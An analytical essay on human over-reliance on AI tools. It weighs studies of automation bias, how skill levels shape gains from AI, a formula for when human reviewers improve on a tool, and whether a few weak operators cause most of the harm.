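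People who know a little about AI may be more prone to over-rely on it than people who know almost nothing. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. Kahn and colleagues later drew their 702 members of the public from this sample. People with the least AI background tended slightly to reject the algorithm's advice. Over-reliance appeared among people with a little more background, then levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the overconfidence that Kruger and Dunning found among weak students.

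If that is right, a short introduction to AI could turn people who distrust the tool into people who trust it too much. The top of the curve is uncertain, though, because only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both factual questions about AI correctly, according to Kahn and colleagues. The measure of background gave these questions one-fifth of the weight and relied mostly on how much people had heard about AI or used it, so it reflects exposure more than understanding. The cadet study found no effect of AI background, but it tested for a steady rise or fall and could easily have missed a rise that levels off.

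Knowing one's own limits doesn't prevent over-reliance either, because it doesn't help anyone spot the cases where the tool is wrong. Inexperienced radiologists in the mammography study gave the AI a median rating of 9 out of 10 for accuracy and their own skill a rating of 2, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*. They weren't overconfident, and if anything, their modesty gave them a reason to accept the wrong suggestions.

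The pathologists who were confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI less, but those who were confident in their assisted estimates relied on it more. The AI may have created some of that confidence in the assisted estimates, since agreeing with a computer is reassuring. People's confidence after seeing the tool's answer may therefore be a poor guide to whether they need help.

Practice with chatbots does not seem to make people better judges of the work they do with them, either. In the experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, the most experienced AI users were also the most overconfident.

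### How experienced users supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how users' supervision of Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and running software, changes with experience. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can let it proceed without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience gave it full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that share had risen to more than 40%.

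Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that they may not simply have grown complacent. Anthropic suggests that new users inspect each step before it happens, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence that experienced users catch more mistakes. A user who reviews each action before it runs can reject a bad one without interrupting, so the count leaves out much of the checking that new users do. Across all users, only 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it, and may have trusted it more from the start.

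Most importantly, nobody counted the mistakes users missed. Moray's objection about the gauges applies here too, because checking less often isn't complacent if the agent rarely fails or if tests will catch its failures later. We can't tell from the approval figures alone whether experienced users have found a better way to supervise or have just stopped checking.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looks at knowledge of the task instead of time spent with the tool. The company had Claude, its AI model, read about 400,000 sessions and rate how well each user seemed to understand the task. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counted as a beginner, while an accountant who had never programmed but knew exactly which rules a script had to follow counted as an expert.

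Sessions by novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or above. Verified success required hard evidence, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation. When a session ran into trouble, experts still reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

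Job titles mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. If a company let only its programmers use a coding agent, it would exclude many people who could use it well and still give it to programmers working on problems they didn't understand.

These figures need the same caution as Potts and Sudhof's study of chatbot conversations. Claude's rating of expertise depended partly on whether the user corrected it, and correcting an agent can also make a session succeed. The troubled sessions were ones where something had visibly failed, such as a test. A session could count as a success if a novice missed a hidden flaw and confirmed that the work was fine.

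Experts also have more work to check. A typical instruction from a novice led the agent to take about five actions and produce 600 words of output, while one from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words, more than five times as much text. If mistakes are spread evenly through the output, an expert would have to miss them at less than a fifth of the novice's rate to leave fewer mistakes per instruction.

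### How large is the advantage?

When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists misrated about 80% of the mammograms and very experienced ones about 55%, so the novices made roughly one and a half times as many errors. Members of the public followed wrong advice about 2.2 times as often as the cadets, though the cadets' advantage may not have come from skill. These comparisons don't suggest that skill cuts missed errors to a fifth.

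Experts seem to miss fewer of a tool's errors than novices do, but they still miss many. Wrong advice affects people at every skill level, and the least skilled usually end up with the most errors, so Premise 2 holds on average, at least for tasks like these. But an expert who lets through half the share of errors that a novice does will still leave more errors behind if the expert does three times as much work with the tool.

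## What weak and strong users get out of the same tool

The weakest-operator argument includes the tool's errors that weak users let through but omits the errors they would have made without the tool, which may be far more numerous. If AI helps the weakest people most, giving it to them could reduce total harm even though they remain the worst at checking it. This is probably the strongest reply to the argument, and good evidence supports it.

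### Customer support and consulting

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a large company that sells business software. The workers, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions by text chat. From late 2020, about 1,600 of them got an AI assistant that suggested replies, which they could use, edit or ignore. They got it at different times, so the researchers could compare workers who had it with those still waiting.

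The assistant raised the number of problems workers solved per hour by 15% on average. The least skilled fifth of workers improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth had no measurable gain. Workers with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months' experience who didn't. Regression to the mean could produce a similar pattern, but the researchers found little sign of it, since strong workers' output kept rising too.

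Besides working faster, the newest workers solved a larger share of their customers' problems, and their customers were happier. Both measures fell slightly among the best workers. The assistant probably helped weaker workers more because it had learned from the company's own past chats, with extra weight on those of top performers. It gave weaker workers replies similar to a good colleague's, but top performers had little to learn from them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that the suggestions distracted the top performers or tempted them to take the easy option. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, also reports signs that AI can disrupt the work of top performers.

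A tool multiplies errors along with output only if people have extra work to do with it. Before workers had the assistant, each handled about 2.4 chats an hour and solved 82% of them, which left 0.43 unsolved. With the assistant, the averages imply about 2.8 chats an hour, 83% solved and 0.46 unsolved, so each worker failed slightly more customers per hour. But faster work presumably didn't give customers more problems, so the company as a whole would have failed no more of them than before.

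Brynjolfsson and colleagues list other experiments, on writing, programming, a law exam and management consulting, in which less skilled people gained most. In the consulting experiment, which Dell'Acqua and colleagues published in 2023, consultants with below-average scores improved by 43% with GPT-4 and the others by 17% on tasks that GPT-4 could do well. On tasks beyond its abilities, access to GPT-4 could make consultants do worse. Both kinds of task can look equally difficult, so a consultant can't tell from a task's difficulty whether GPT-4 will help.

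### Kenyan businesses and Sierra Leonean classrooms

In the working paper *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues found almost the opposite of the customer-support result. They followed 640 small-business owners in Kenya for five months and gave some of them, chosen at random, access to a GPT-4 assistant for business advice. Owners whose businesses had been doing well earned just over 15% more with the assistant, while those whose businesses had been doing badly earned about 8% less. The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a loss of nearly 10% and says only that high performers "may have benefited".

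The study detected no effect on the average business, so reporting only the average would have hidden both results. The low performers' loss matters more for the weakest-operator argument. In customer support, weak users improved but were still weaker than strong ones. In Kenya, low performers with the assistant did worse than similar owners without it. Regression to the mean can't explain this difference, because it would have affected both groups equally.

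Strong and weak owners asked similar questions and got similar advice. They differed in which advice they acted on.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes. For eight weeks, pupils in half of the classes spent some lessons working in pairs with Gemini, Google's chatbot. They scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than the other pupils on a test that an outside organisation wrote and marked, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

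Pupils who were already good at maths gained most. The effect grew by about 0.2 standard deviations for each standard deviation of initial skill. If that relationship is linear, a pupil one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45 standard deviations, and a pupil one below gained about 0.06. Google suspects that motivation, reading and familiarity with computers held the weaker pupils back, but the trial can't separate these explanations. Pupils also shared devices, so a weak pupil may have watched a stronger partner do the work.

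### Whether the user has to judge the advice

The most plausible explanation for these differences is that weak users gain when they can safely use the tool's output, and gain little or lose when they have to judge which parts of it are good.

The customer-support workers did have to use some judgment, and they followed only 38% of the assistant's suggestions. But weak and strong workers followed similar shares, and the weak ones still gained, so choosing badly can't have hurt them much. The company that built the assistant had done much of the judging for them by training it on successful chats about the same products, and the assistant made no suggestions when it had too little data on a topic. A worker who picked a poor reply would also often find out from the customer's next message.

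A Kenyan shopkeeper had none of this help. Advice to lower prices or advertise more can be right for one shop and ruinous for the one next door, and the results may take months to show. Even then, the owner can't easily tell whether the advice or something else caused them. Judgement may not be the only factor, though, since an owner with less money might choose equally good advice but be unable to carry it out properly.

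The consulting experiment supports the explanation more directly than a comparison of the customer-support and Kenyan studies, because the same tool helped with some tasks and hurt performance on others. The other two studies differ in almost everything, including the kind of work, the software and the measure of success. A much better test would give the same people the same advice with and without the bad parts filtered out, but nobody has done this yet.

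The classroom trial fits this explanation less well. Gemini gave pupils a direct solution in only 2.1% of its messages and asked guiding questions in 76.4%, so pupils had little advice to accept or reject. They still had to read the questions and think of answers. This suggests a broader explanation, that strong users gain more whenever the result depends on what they contribute, such as judging advice or answering questions.

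In *AI is an intelligence multiplier*, the mathematician and programmer John D. Cook argues that the best programmers have gained the most from AI. Cook also describes getting emails from amateurs who want their AI-written proofs of famous conjectures checked because they can't tell that the proofs are worthless. This is opinion, and Cook's inbox is a skewed sample, since people with a sound proof have less need to ask a stranger for help. But the emails illustrate how users who can't judge AI output may pass that job to someone else, a burden that studies of individual performance don't measure.

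### People as the bottleneck

A medical experiment shows how much of a tool's ability can be lost when people use it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of a patient, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The rest used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

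Given the full description, the chatbots alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. People without a chatbot did better than those using one, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, often because the user hadn't told them enough. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The chatbots also made mistakes. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

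An even larger loss came when people left the right condition out of their answers after the chatbot had mentioned it. In a typical conversation, the chatbot suggested about two possible conditions, and 34% of these suggestions were correct. Of the conditions people put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, so they would have done almost as well by picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

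Bean and colleagues tested a cross-section of adults, but didn't compare them with doctors or rank them by medical knowledge. So the experiment shows that ordinary users can limit how well the tool works, but not that the weakest users limit it more. The participants also weren't ill. Someone with a real headache knows more about it than a person reading a script, and has a stronger reason to keep asking questions.

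The gap between the chatbots alone and people using them was also much smaller for the decision about what to do. The chatbots alone chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases, so even a perfect user would have got wrong advice nearly half the time. The figure was below 44.2% for people using the chatbots and about 43% across all participants.

All three chatbots are old by now. Better ones may ask for missing symptoms, which would fix part of the problem, but we can't tell whether they do from medical exam scores. The three chatbots' scores on exam questions about the same topics had almost no relation to how well people did when using them. Tests in which another AI model played the patient gave better results than tests with people, and only weakly predicted how well people did.

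### When two are worse than one

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

The result depended most on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both, beating people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. Neither explanations of the AI's advice nor statements of its confidence made a significant difference.

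Two tasks from one of these experiments, by Cabrera and colleagues, make the pattern concrete. The AI was right 73% of the time on both:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. For example, people who could barely tell fake reviews from real ones had little chance of telling good advice about reviews from bad. If this is right, whether a user is weak or strong depends on how they compare with the tool, and a strong user can become a weak one when the tool improves.

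People may also need to find out when they were wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reexamines the 74 papers behind those experiments and reports that human–AI combinations did somewhat better when participants learned the correct answers afterwards. Explanations were associated with better results when people got this feedback and worse results when they didn't. The pattern is tentative, because studies with feedback may have differed from the others in many ways, but it fits the contrast between the support workers, whose customers replied at once, and the Kenyan shopkeepers.

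The pooled experiments all appeared before July 2023, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks. Diagnosis may be one of them. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, reported that Microsoft's system MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed up to 85% of difficult published cases. The 21 physicians it was compared with got 19.9% right, but the comparison was unfair to them. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* points out that they were all generalists and weren't allowed textbooks, search engines or colleagues.

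The cases were also simulated, and a generalist would normally call a specialist for a very hard one. The physicians worked without AI, so the figures don't measure how well they would do with the system's help. The pooled experiments give some reason to expect that a physician who reviewed the system's diagnoses would score between the unaided physicians and the system alone.

### When a reviewer adds value

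Whether a reviewer improves on a tool depends on the tool's error rate (e), the reviewer's catch rate (c) and the reviewer's spoil rate (s). The spoil rate is the share of the tool's correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns.

The tool gets a share 1 − e of its outputs right, and the reviewer leaves a share 1 − s of those alone. Of the wrong outputs, e, the reviewer corrects a share c. So the share that ends up right is:

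joint accuracy = (1 − e)(1 − s) + e × c

Without a reviewer, accuracy is simply 1 − e. The reviewer helps if the errors corrected, e × c, outnumber the right answers spoiled, (1 − e) × s. Rearranged, the condition is:

c / s > (1 − e) / e

Suppose a tool is wrong 5% of the time. It gives 19 right answers for every wrong one, so a reviewer improves accuracy only if their catch rate is more than 19 times their spoil rate. For a reviewer who catches 30% of the errors and spoils 2% of the right answers, the catch rate is only 15 times the spoil rate. In 10,000 outputs, this person corrects 150 of the 500 errors and spoils 190 of the 9,500 right answers, so accuracy falls from 95% to 94.6%.

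The same reviewer would be a clear asset with a worse tool. If the tool were wrong 20% of the time, the reviewer would raise accuracy from 80% to 84.4%. The better the tool, the less a reviewer can afford to spoil:

| Tool error rate (e) | c must exceed s by a factor of | Highest useful s if c = 30% | Highest useful s if c = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 7.5% | 20% |
| 10% | 9 | 3.3% | 8.9% |
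| 5% | 19 | 1.6% | 4.2% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.3% | 0.8% |

Few studies report both how often people catch a tool's errors and how often they object to its correct outputs. In the study of an AI judge for teaching videos, experts flagged 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct outputs. If they had overturned every output they objected to, and corrected every error they flagged, they would have improved on the judge only if it was wrong more than about 18.5% of the time.

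Someone who accepts every output has a catch rate and a spoil rate of zero, so under the formula they are exactly as accurate as the tool. Weak users who know their limits can therefore get the full benefit of a good tool without catching any errors. In 10,000 outputs, a person who accepts everything leaves 500 wrong. The reviewer in the example, whose changes add more errors than they remove, leaves 540. A strong reviewer who catches 80% of the errors and spoils 1% of the correct outputs leaves 195.

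Lehner, Mullin and Cohen reached much the same conclusion in a different way in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013), first written in the days of expert systems. They imagined an aid that is right 70% of the time and a user who, working alone, is right 60% of the time. The user considers the aid's advice and accepts it half the time, regardless of whether it is good. Otherwise, the user tries to solve the problem in the remaining time, with a 40% chance of success. Together they are right 55% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5), which is worse than either alone.

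Next, they gave the user some ability to tell good advice from bad, so that the user accepted 70% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong. Accuracy rose to 66%, which was better than the user alone but worse than always following the aid.

Their version separates two steps that the catch rate combines, rejecting wrong advice and then finding the right answer. The user in this example rejects 70% of the wrong advice but then finds the right answer only 40% of the time, so the catch rate is 28%. The user also rejects 30% of the right advice and goes wrong in 60% of those cases, so the spoil rate is 18%. The catch rate is about 1.6 times the spoil rate, but with an aid that is wrong 30% of the time, it would have to be about 2.3 times for the user to fix as many answers as they spoil.

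Lehner and colleagues also considered a user who can't judge the aid at all but correctly predicts, 70% of the time, whether they would solve the problem alone. This user works alone when they expect to succeed and otherwise follows the aid. If the prediction takes no time, they are right 74% of the time, more often than the user or the aid alone. So judging one's own ability accurately can help more than judging the tool moderately well.

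### Doctors who would have done better to copy

One experiment gives enough detail to test the formula on real reviewers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians then saw an AI system's answer, with the sources it cited, and could change their own answers.

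The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, so the system was a success by the usual standard. But the published counts imply that the system was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%, so the physicians would have scored higher by copying it every time.

When the system was wrong, the physicians still ended up with the right answer in 31 of 92 cases, a catch rate of 34%. When it was right, they ended up with a wrong answer in 67 of 644 cases, a spoil rate of 10%. Because the system's error rate was 12.5%, the catch rate had to be seven times the spoil rate for the physicians to match the system's accuracy, but it was only about three times as high. In 61 of the 67 spoiled cases, the physicians had started with a wrong answer and didn't adopt the system's right one, so over-reliance did less damage here than under-reliance.

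These results don't show that the doctors should defer to the system in a clinic, because the questions came from public collections, which the underlying model may have seen in training, and patients don't arrive with a list of possible answers. On open-ended questions from newer case reports, the version of the system built on Llama 4 was right only 62% of the time. At that level, a catch rate of 34% and a spoil rate of 10% would raise accuracy to about 68%. The physicians' rates might well change with harder questions, but doctors who lower the system's accuracy on exam questions could still raise it on unfamiliar cases.

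The physicians also judged the answers sensibly, by checking whether the sources supported them. The system was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the physicians who checked found a supporting source, and on 65.8% of the others. But relying on the sources misled them badly when the system was wrong. Physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support the system's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when a source did. The numbers are small, and physicians who were already wavering may have read the sources more generously. Still, adding citations to a tool could make its remaining errors harder to catch, even if it helps people accept more of the right answers.

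### When some errors matter more

The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, though in real work they rarely are. If a tool's error does k times as much harm as a spoiled output, the required ratio of catch rate to spoil rate falls to (1 − e) / (k × e). With an error rate of 5% and errors ten times as harmful, the catch rate has to be only 1.9 times the spoil rate. The reviewer who catches 30% of errors and spoils 2% of correct outputs is well worth having under those conditions, and breaks even once a tool error is about 1.3 times as harmful as a spoiled output.

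Accepting a wrong output often does more harm than rejecting a correct one. A pharmacist who holds back a correct prescription usually causes a delay, while one who lets through a tenfold overdose may kill the patient. Reviewers can also reduce the harm from rejecting correct outputs by sending doubtful ones for a second opinion instead of replacing them on the spot. But sometimes overruling the tool is the more dangerous mistake, as when a doctor dismisses a correct warning of cancer.

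## When the weakest operators determine the total harm

A reviewer who spoils more answers than they fix does far more damage reviewing ten thousand cases a year than reviewing ten. So the total harm depends on how much work each operator does, how much harm their mistakes do, and how mistakes by different people combine. The third premise of the weakest-operator argument is that uncaught errors multiply along with output, and the fourth is that good work by strong users doesn't cancel them. Even if both are true, the weakest operators may be responsible for only a small part of the harm.

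### Adding up the errors

The simplest assumption is that harm adds up. With e for the tool's error rate and c for an operator's catch rate, as before:

uncaught errors = the sum, over all operators, of outputs × e × (1 − c)

Suppose 100 people each produce 100 outputs with a tool that is wrong 5% of the time. Ninety of them catch 95% of their errors and together let through 22.5. The other ten catch half of theirs and let through 25. So a tenth of the people account for 53% of the 47.5 uncaught errors.

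Now suppose the tool doubles the strong users' output and multiplies the weak users' output by ten. The ten weak users then account for 250 of the 295 errors that get through, or 85%. But strong users often do the work where mistakes are most harmful. If each of their errors does 20 times as much harm as a weak user's, the weak users' share of the harm falls to 22%.

These catch rates are invented, and they favor the argument, because weak users miss ten times as many errors as strong ones. The gaps in real studies are much smaller. In the mammography experiment, inexperienced radiologists misrated about 80% of the images that came with a wrong suggestion, and very experienced ones misrated about 55%. The last two rows of the table use those figures.

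| Scenario | Harm from 90 strong users | Harm from 10 weak users | Weak users' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal output | 22.5 | 25 | 53% |
| Strong output × 2, weak output × 10 | 45 | 250 | 85% |
| The same, with strong users' errors 20 times as costly | 900 | 250 | 22% |
| Equal output, radiologists' miss rates | 247.5 | 40 | 14% |
| Strong output × 2, weak output × 10, radiologists' miss rates | 495 | 400 | 45% |

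To find out when the weak users cause more than half of the harm, compare one weak user with one strong user. Let r be how many times as many errors the weak user misses, m how many times as much work they do, and k how many times as much each of their errors costs. If a share w of all operators is weak, the condition is:

r × m × k > (1 − w) / w

When a tenth of the operators are weak, the right-hand side is 9. The radiologists' miss rates give an r of about 1.5, so at equal stakes each weak user would have to do six times as much work as a strong one for the weak users to determine the total harm. For the cadets and civilians, where r was about 2.2, each would have to do four times as much. Novices may also give the tool worse information and so get more wrong answers from it, which would reduce the difference in workload required.

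The condition is easier to meet if more operators count as weak. If a third do, the right-hand side is only 2, and the civilians' miss rate alone is enough to meet it. But a third of operators is far more than the few incompetent people the argument was originally about.

### Whose output grows?

The tenfold multiplier is the least realistic number in the example, at least for people who could already do the work. In the customer-support study, the weakest fifth of workers solved 36% more problems per hour, and the strongest fifth solved no more than before. These results raise m by a factor of about 1.4, compared with five in the example.

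*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to the company's code). Among the 564 developers active in at least three months, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to the developers' own use of AI, but they can't tell how much of the remaining increase AI caused because it reached everyone at once.

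When engineers started using AI, output rose by about 27% among ordinary engineers and 42% among senior ones, so junior staff didn't gain the most, although the differences between engineering grades were not statistically significant. Output roughly tripled among the quarter of developers who used AI most, while light users gained nothing. Managers are the closest group in the study to the weak operators the argument is about, since many had written little code before. Their output rose by about 86%, though there were only 42 of them.

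Quality did not visibly collapse either, as the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. These reverts grew by an estimated 1.4 times per developer, while all pull requests grew by 1.8 times. Premise 3 therefore holds in a weak form, because there were more mistakes to undo in total, but they grew more slowly than the amount of work.

However, a change is reverted only if somebody notices a mistake, and the share of changes at this company that any human colleague reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that drew a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, and automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Bug fixes also grew faster than other work, by 2.6 times per developer, and He and colleagues can't say whether these repaired old code or new AI-written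 code. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but concede that their measures miss defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain.

The fall in review matters because the model treats each person's catch rate as their own, whereas in a company colleagues catch part of what the author misses, and their time is limited. A productive developer who submits twice as many changes takes up reviewers' attention that would otherwise go to a beginner's code. More of the beginner's mistakes then get through, even though the beginner is no worse than before.

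Public code shows a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code review in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Colleagues reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with AI. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific people account for it. Among people who run fleets of AI agents, the review rate fell below 30%. Comparable contributors had a rate of only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so the low rate is partly an older habit.

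Fleet operators produce a lot and other people check little of it, so they could contribute more uncaught errors than any beginner, though those figures are not evidence that they are bad programmers. In the model, m matters as much as r, and the people with the highest m may well be among the most skilled.

### When one failure is enough

Some harms increase little after the first mistake. If a hundred engineers can change a hospital's records system, one bad change may take it down for everybody, and a second adds little further harm.

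Suppose each of 90 strong operators has a 0.1% chance of causing such a failure and each of ten weak operators has a 5% chance. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (0.999^90 × 0.95^10), or 45%. Removing the ten weak operators would lower it to 9%, while eliminating every mistake by the strong operators would lower it only to 40%. In this example, the weakest operators set most of the risk, and the skill of the others makes little difference.

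Economists have studied this kind of problem as a question about public goods, which benefit everyone no matter who provides them. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the total amount of a public good is not always the sum of individual contributions. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets the level of the smallest contribution, just as a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when many people compete for a single prize and one success is enough.

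Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies these rules to computer systems and illustrates them with a city's defences. In the total-effort case, the strength of the wall depends on all the builders' work together. In the weakest-link case, attackers will come over the lowest point. In the best-shot case, the city has several walls and only the highest matters. Adding people makes a system more reliable in the total-effort case, but less reliable in the weakest-link case because a larger group is likely to include somebody worse. This is close to the weakest-operator argument, and it is a reason to worry about tools with a very large number of users.

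The hospital example doesn't quite fit a strict weakest-link rule, under which ten weak operators would be no worse than one. In the example, adding one weak operator to the 90 strong ones gives a 13% chance of failure, and adding ten gives 45%. The number of strong operators matters too, since about 513 people with a 0.1% risk each are together as dangerous as ten people with a 5% risk each. So when one failure is enough to cause the harm and millions of people use a tool, the careful majority can pose more danger than a small careless group.

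Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, worked out what happens when success depends on every task in a chain. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because one kind of component, the O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold. A worker's skill, q, is the share of the product's value that survives their step on average. Leaving aside capital, expected output is proportional to:

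q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

With ten workers who each have a q of 0.99, the product keeps about 90% of its value. If one of them has a q of 0.5 instead, it keeps about 46%. Hiring a second mediocre worker for the same step doesn't help, since Kremer assumes that quantity can't replace quality.

A weak worker also does the most damage among strong colleagues, because there is more value to destroy. Dropping one worker's skill from 0.95 to 0.90 lowers the value of a chain by 4.6 points if the other nine workers have a skill of 0.99, and by 0.7 points if they have 0.80. Firms with good staff will therefore pay the most for another good worker, and Kremer's model predicts that people of similar skill end up working together. When a product is made in stages, the best workers end up in the later stages, where a mistake wastes the most. Kremer's example is Rembrandt, whose assistants prepared the canvas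 and painted most of a figure before he did the face and hands.

If real labour markets work this way, weak operators should mostly end up on work where they can't do much damage. But that requires employers to know who is weak, and the radiologists in the mammography study were hard to tell apart when the AI's suggestions were right.

When several people check the same output, only one of them has to catch a mistake, so checking is close to a best-shot case. If the author catches 50% of errors and a reviewer independently catches 80% of the rest, only 10% get through. Premise 4 fails here because a strong reviewer's good work does cancel a weak author's bad work.

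The weakness of best-shot cases is that everyone can hope somebody else will do the job. In Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments (*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, 1989), people relied on others' contributions most under the best-shot rule and least under the weakest-link rule, as the theory predicts. This may be why Skitka's pairs of pilots and co-pilots made about as many errors as people working alone. The 10% above is also optimistic if the author checks less carefully once there is a reviewer.

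### Do a few professionals cause most of the harm?

Medicine has long-running records of which practitioners get sued or complained about. They cover ordinary practice, not AI use, but they can show how far harm is concentrated in a few practitioners when all hold the same qualification.

Paid malpractice claims are only partly concentrated among a few doctors. In *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims* (2016), David Studdert and colleagues analysed 66,426 claims that American doctors or their insurers paid between 2005 and 2014. About 1% of doctors accounted for 32% of the claims, and the other 68% came from doctors with a single claim each.

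Chance alone would also produce clusters. Paid claims are so rare that most doctors have none in ten years, and a small minority would account for all of them even if every doctor were equally good. If the claims had been spread at random across roughly 880,000 doctors, those with two or more would have had about 7% of the claims. The real figure was more than four times that, so chance explains part of the clustering but not most of it.

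Hyman, Lerner and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Past and Future Paid Medical Malpractice Claims*, tested the role of luck more directly by asking whether claims in 2009–2013 predicted claims in 2014–2018. Among doctors with no earlier claim, 3.3% had at least one in the later period, compared with 12.4% of those with one earlier claim and 37% of those with three or more. If claims were random, the figure would have been about 5% in every group. The pattern held in both high-risk and lower-risk specialties in Illinois, the only state where they had data on specialty.

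So some doctors are at much higher risk, but the same counts show that they account for little of the total. Of the 33,589 doctors who had a claim in the later period, 83% had none in the earlier period and 4% had two or more. If a regulator had stopped that 4% from practising, it would have prevented only a small part of the later claims.

This probably understates the concentration, since many risky doctors will have had a clean five-year record by luck. Even so, it illustrates the condition in the model. A group with ten times the average risk can still cause only a minor part of the harm if it is small enough.

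Patients' complaints are also concentrated among a few doctors. *Identification of doctors at risk of recurrent complaints* (Bismark, Spittal and colleagues, 2013) examined 18,907 formal complaints by Australian patients and found that 3% of doctors accounted for 49% of them. Doctors with ten or more complaints had about 30 times the risk of another complaint as doctors with one. The agencies that handled the complaints generally didn't rule on whether they were justified. Nearly a quarter concerned communication, such as a doctor's manner, so a doctor with excellent judgement could rank among the worst for being rude.

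The bigger problem is that Bismark and colleagues counted complaints per doctor rather than per patient, so a doctor who treats three times as many people will attract more complaints at the same level of skill. The type of work matters too. Compared with general practitioners, plastic surgeons had twice the risk of further complaints, and anaesthetists, whose patients are mostly unconscious, had about a third less.

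Hyman and colleagues had no data on patient numbers either. They reply that each doctor serves as their own comparison, since most doctors see a fairly steady number of patients over time. But steady differences in caseload could themselves make past claims predict future ones, because a doctor who is always twice as busy as another will tend to have more claims in both periods.

A later Australian study, *Identification of practitioners at high risk of complaints to health profession regulators*, included data on working hours. Surgeons drew 112 complaints per 1,000 years of practice, 49% more than general practitioners, who drew 75. When the model adjusted for hours and other characteristics, such as age and sex, the surgeons' risk was only about 19% higher. Hours are still a rough guide to how many patients someone sees, and they don't measure how ill the patients are. In a news report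 by Boodman (2016), Studdert conceded that some doctors take on riskier patients but didn't think this explained everything, and he called substandard care "the obvious candidate".

A doctor may have many malpractice claims because of poor skill or because of seeing many patients. The reason doesn't change the total harm, but it matters a great deal to the weakest-operator argument, which is that incompetence causes the harm. AI could make the two reasons even harder to separate, since it lets some people do far more work than others.

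### Errors that every user shares

The model also assumes that catching an error depends on who is checking. But users of the same tool may receive the same wrong answer, and some wrong answers will look right to nearly everyone.

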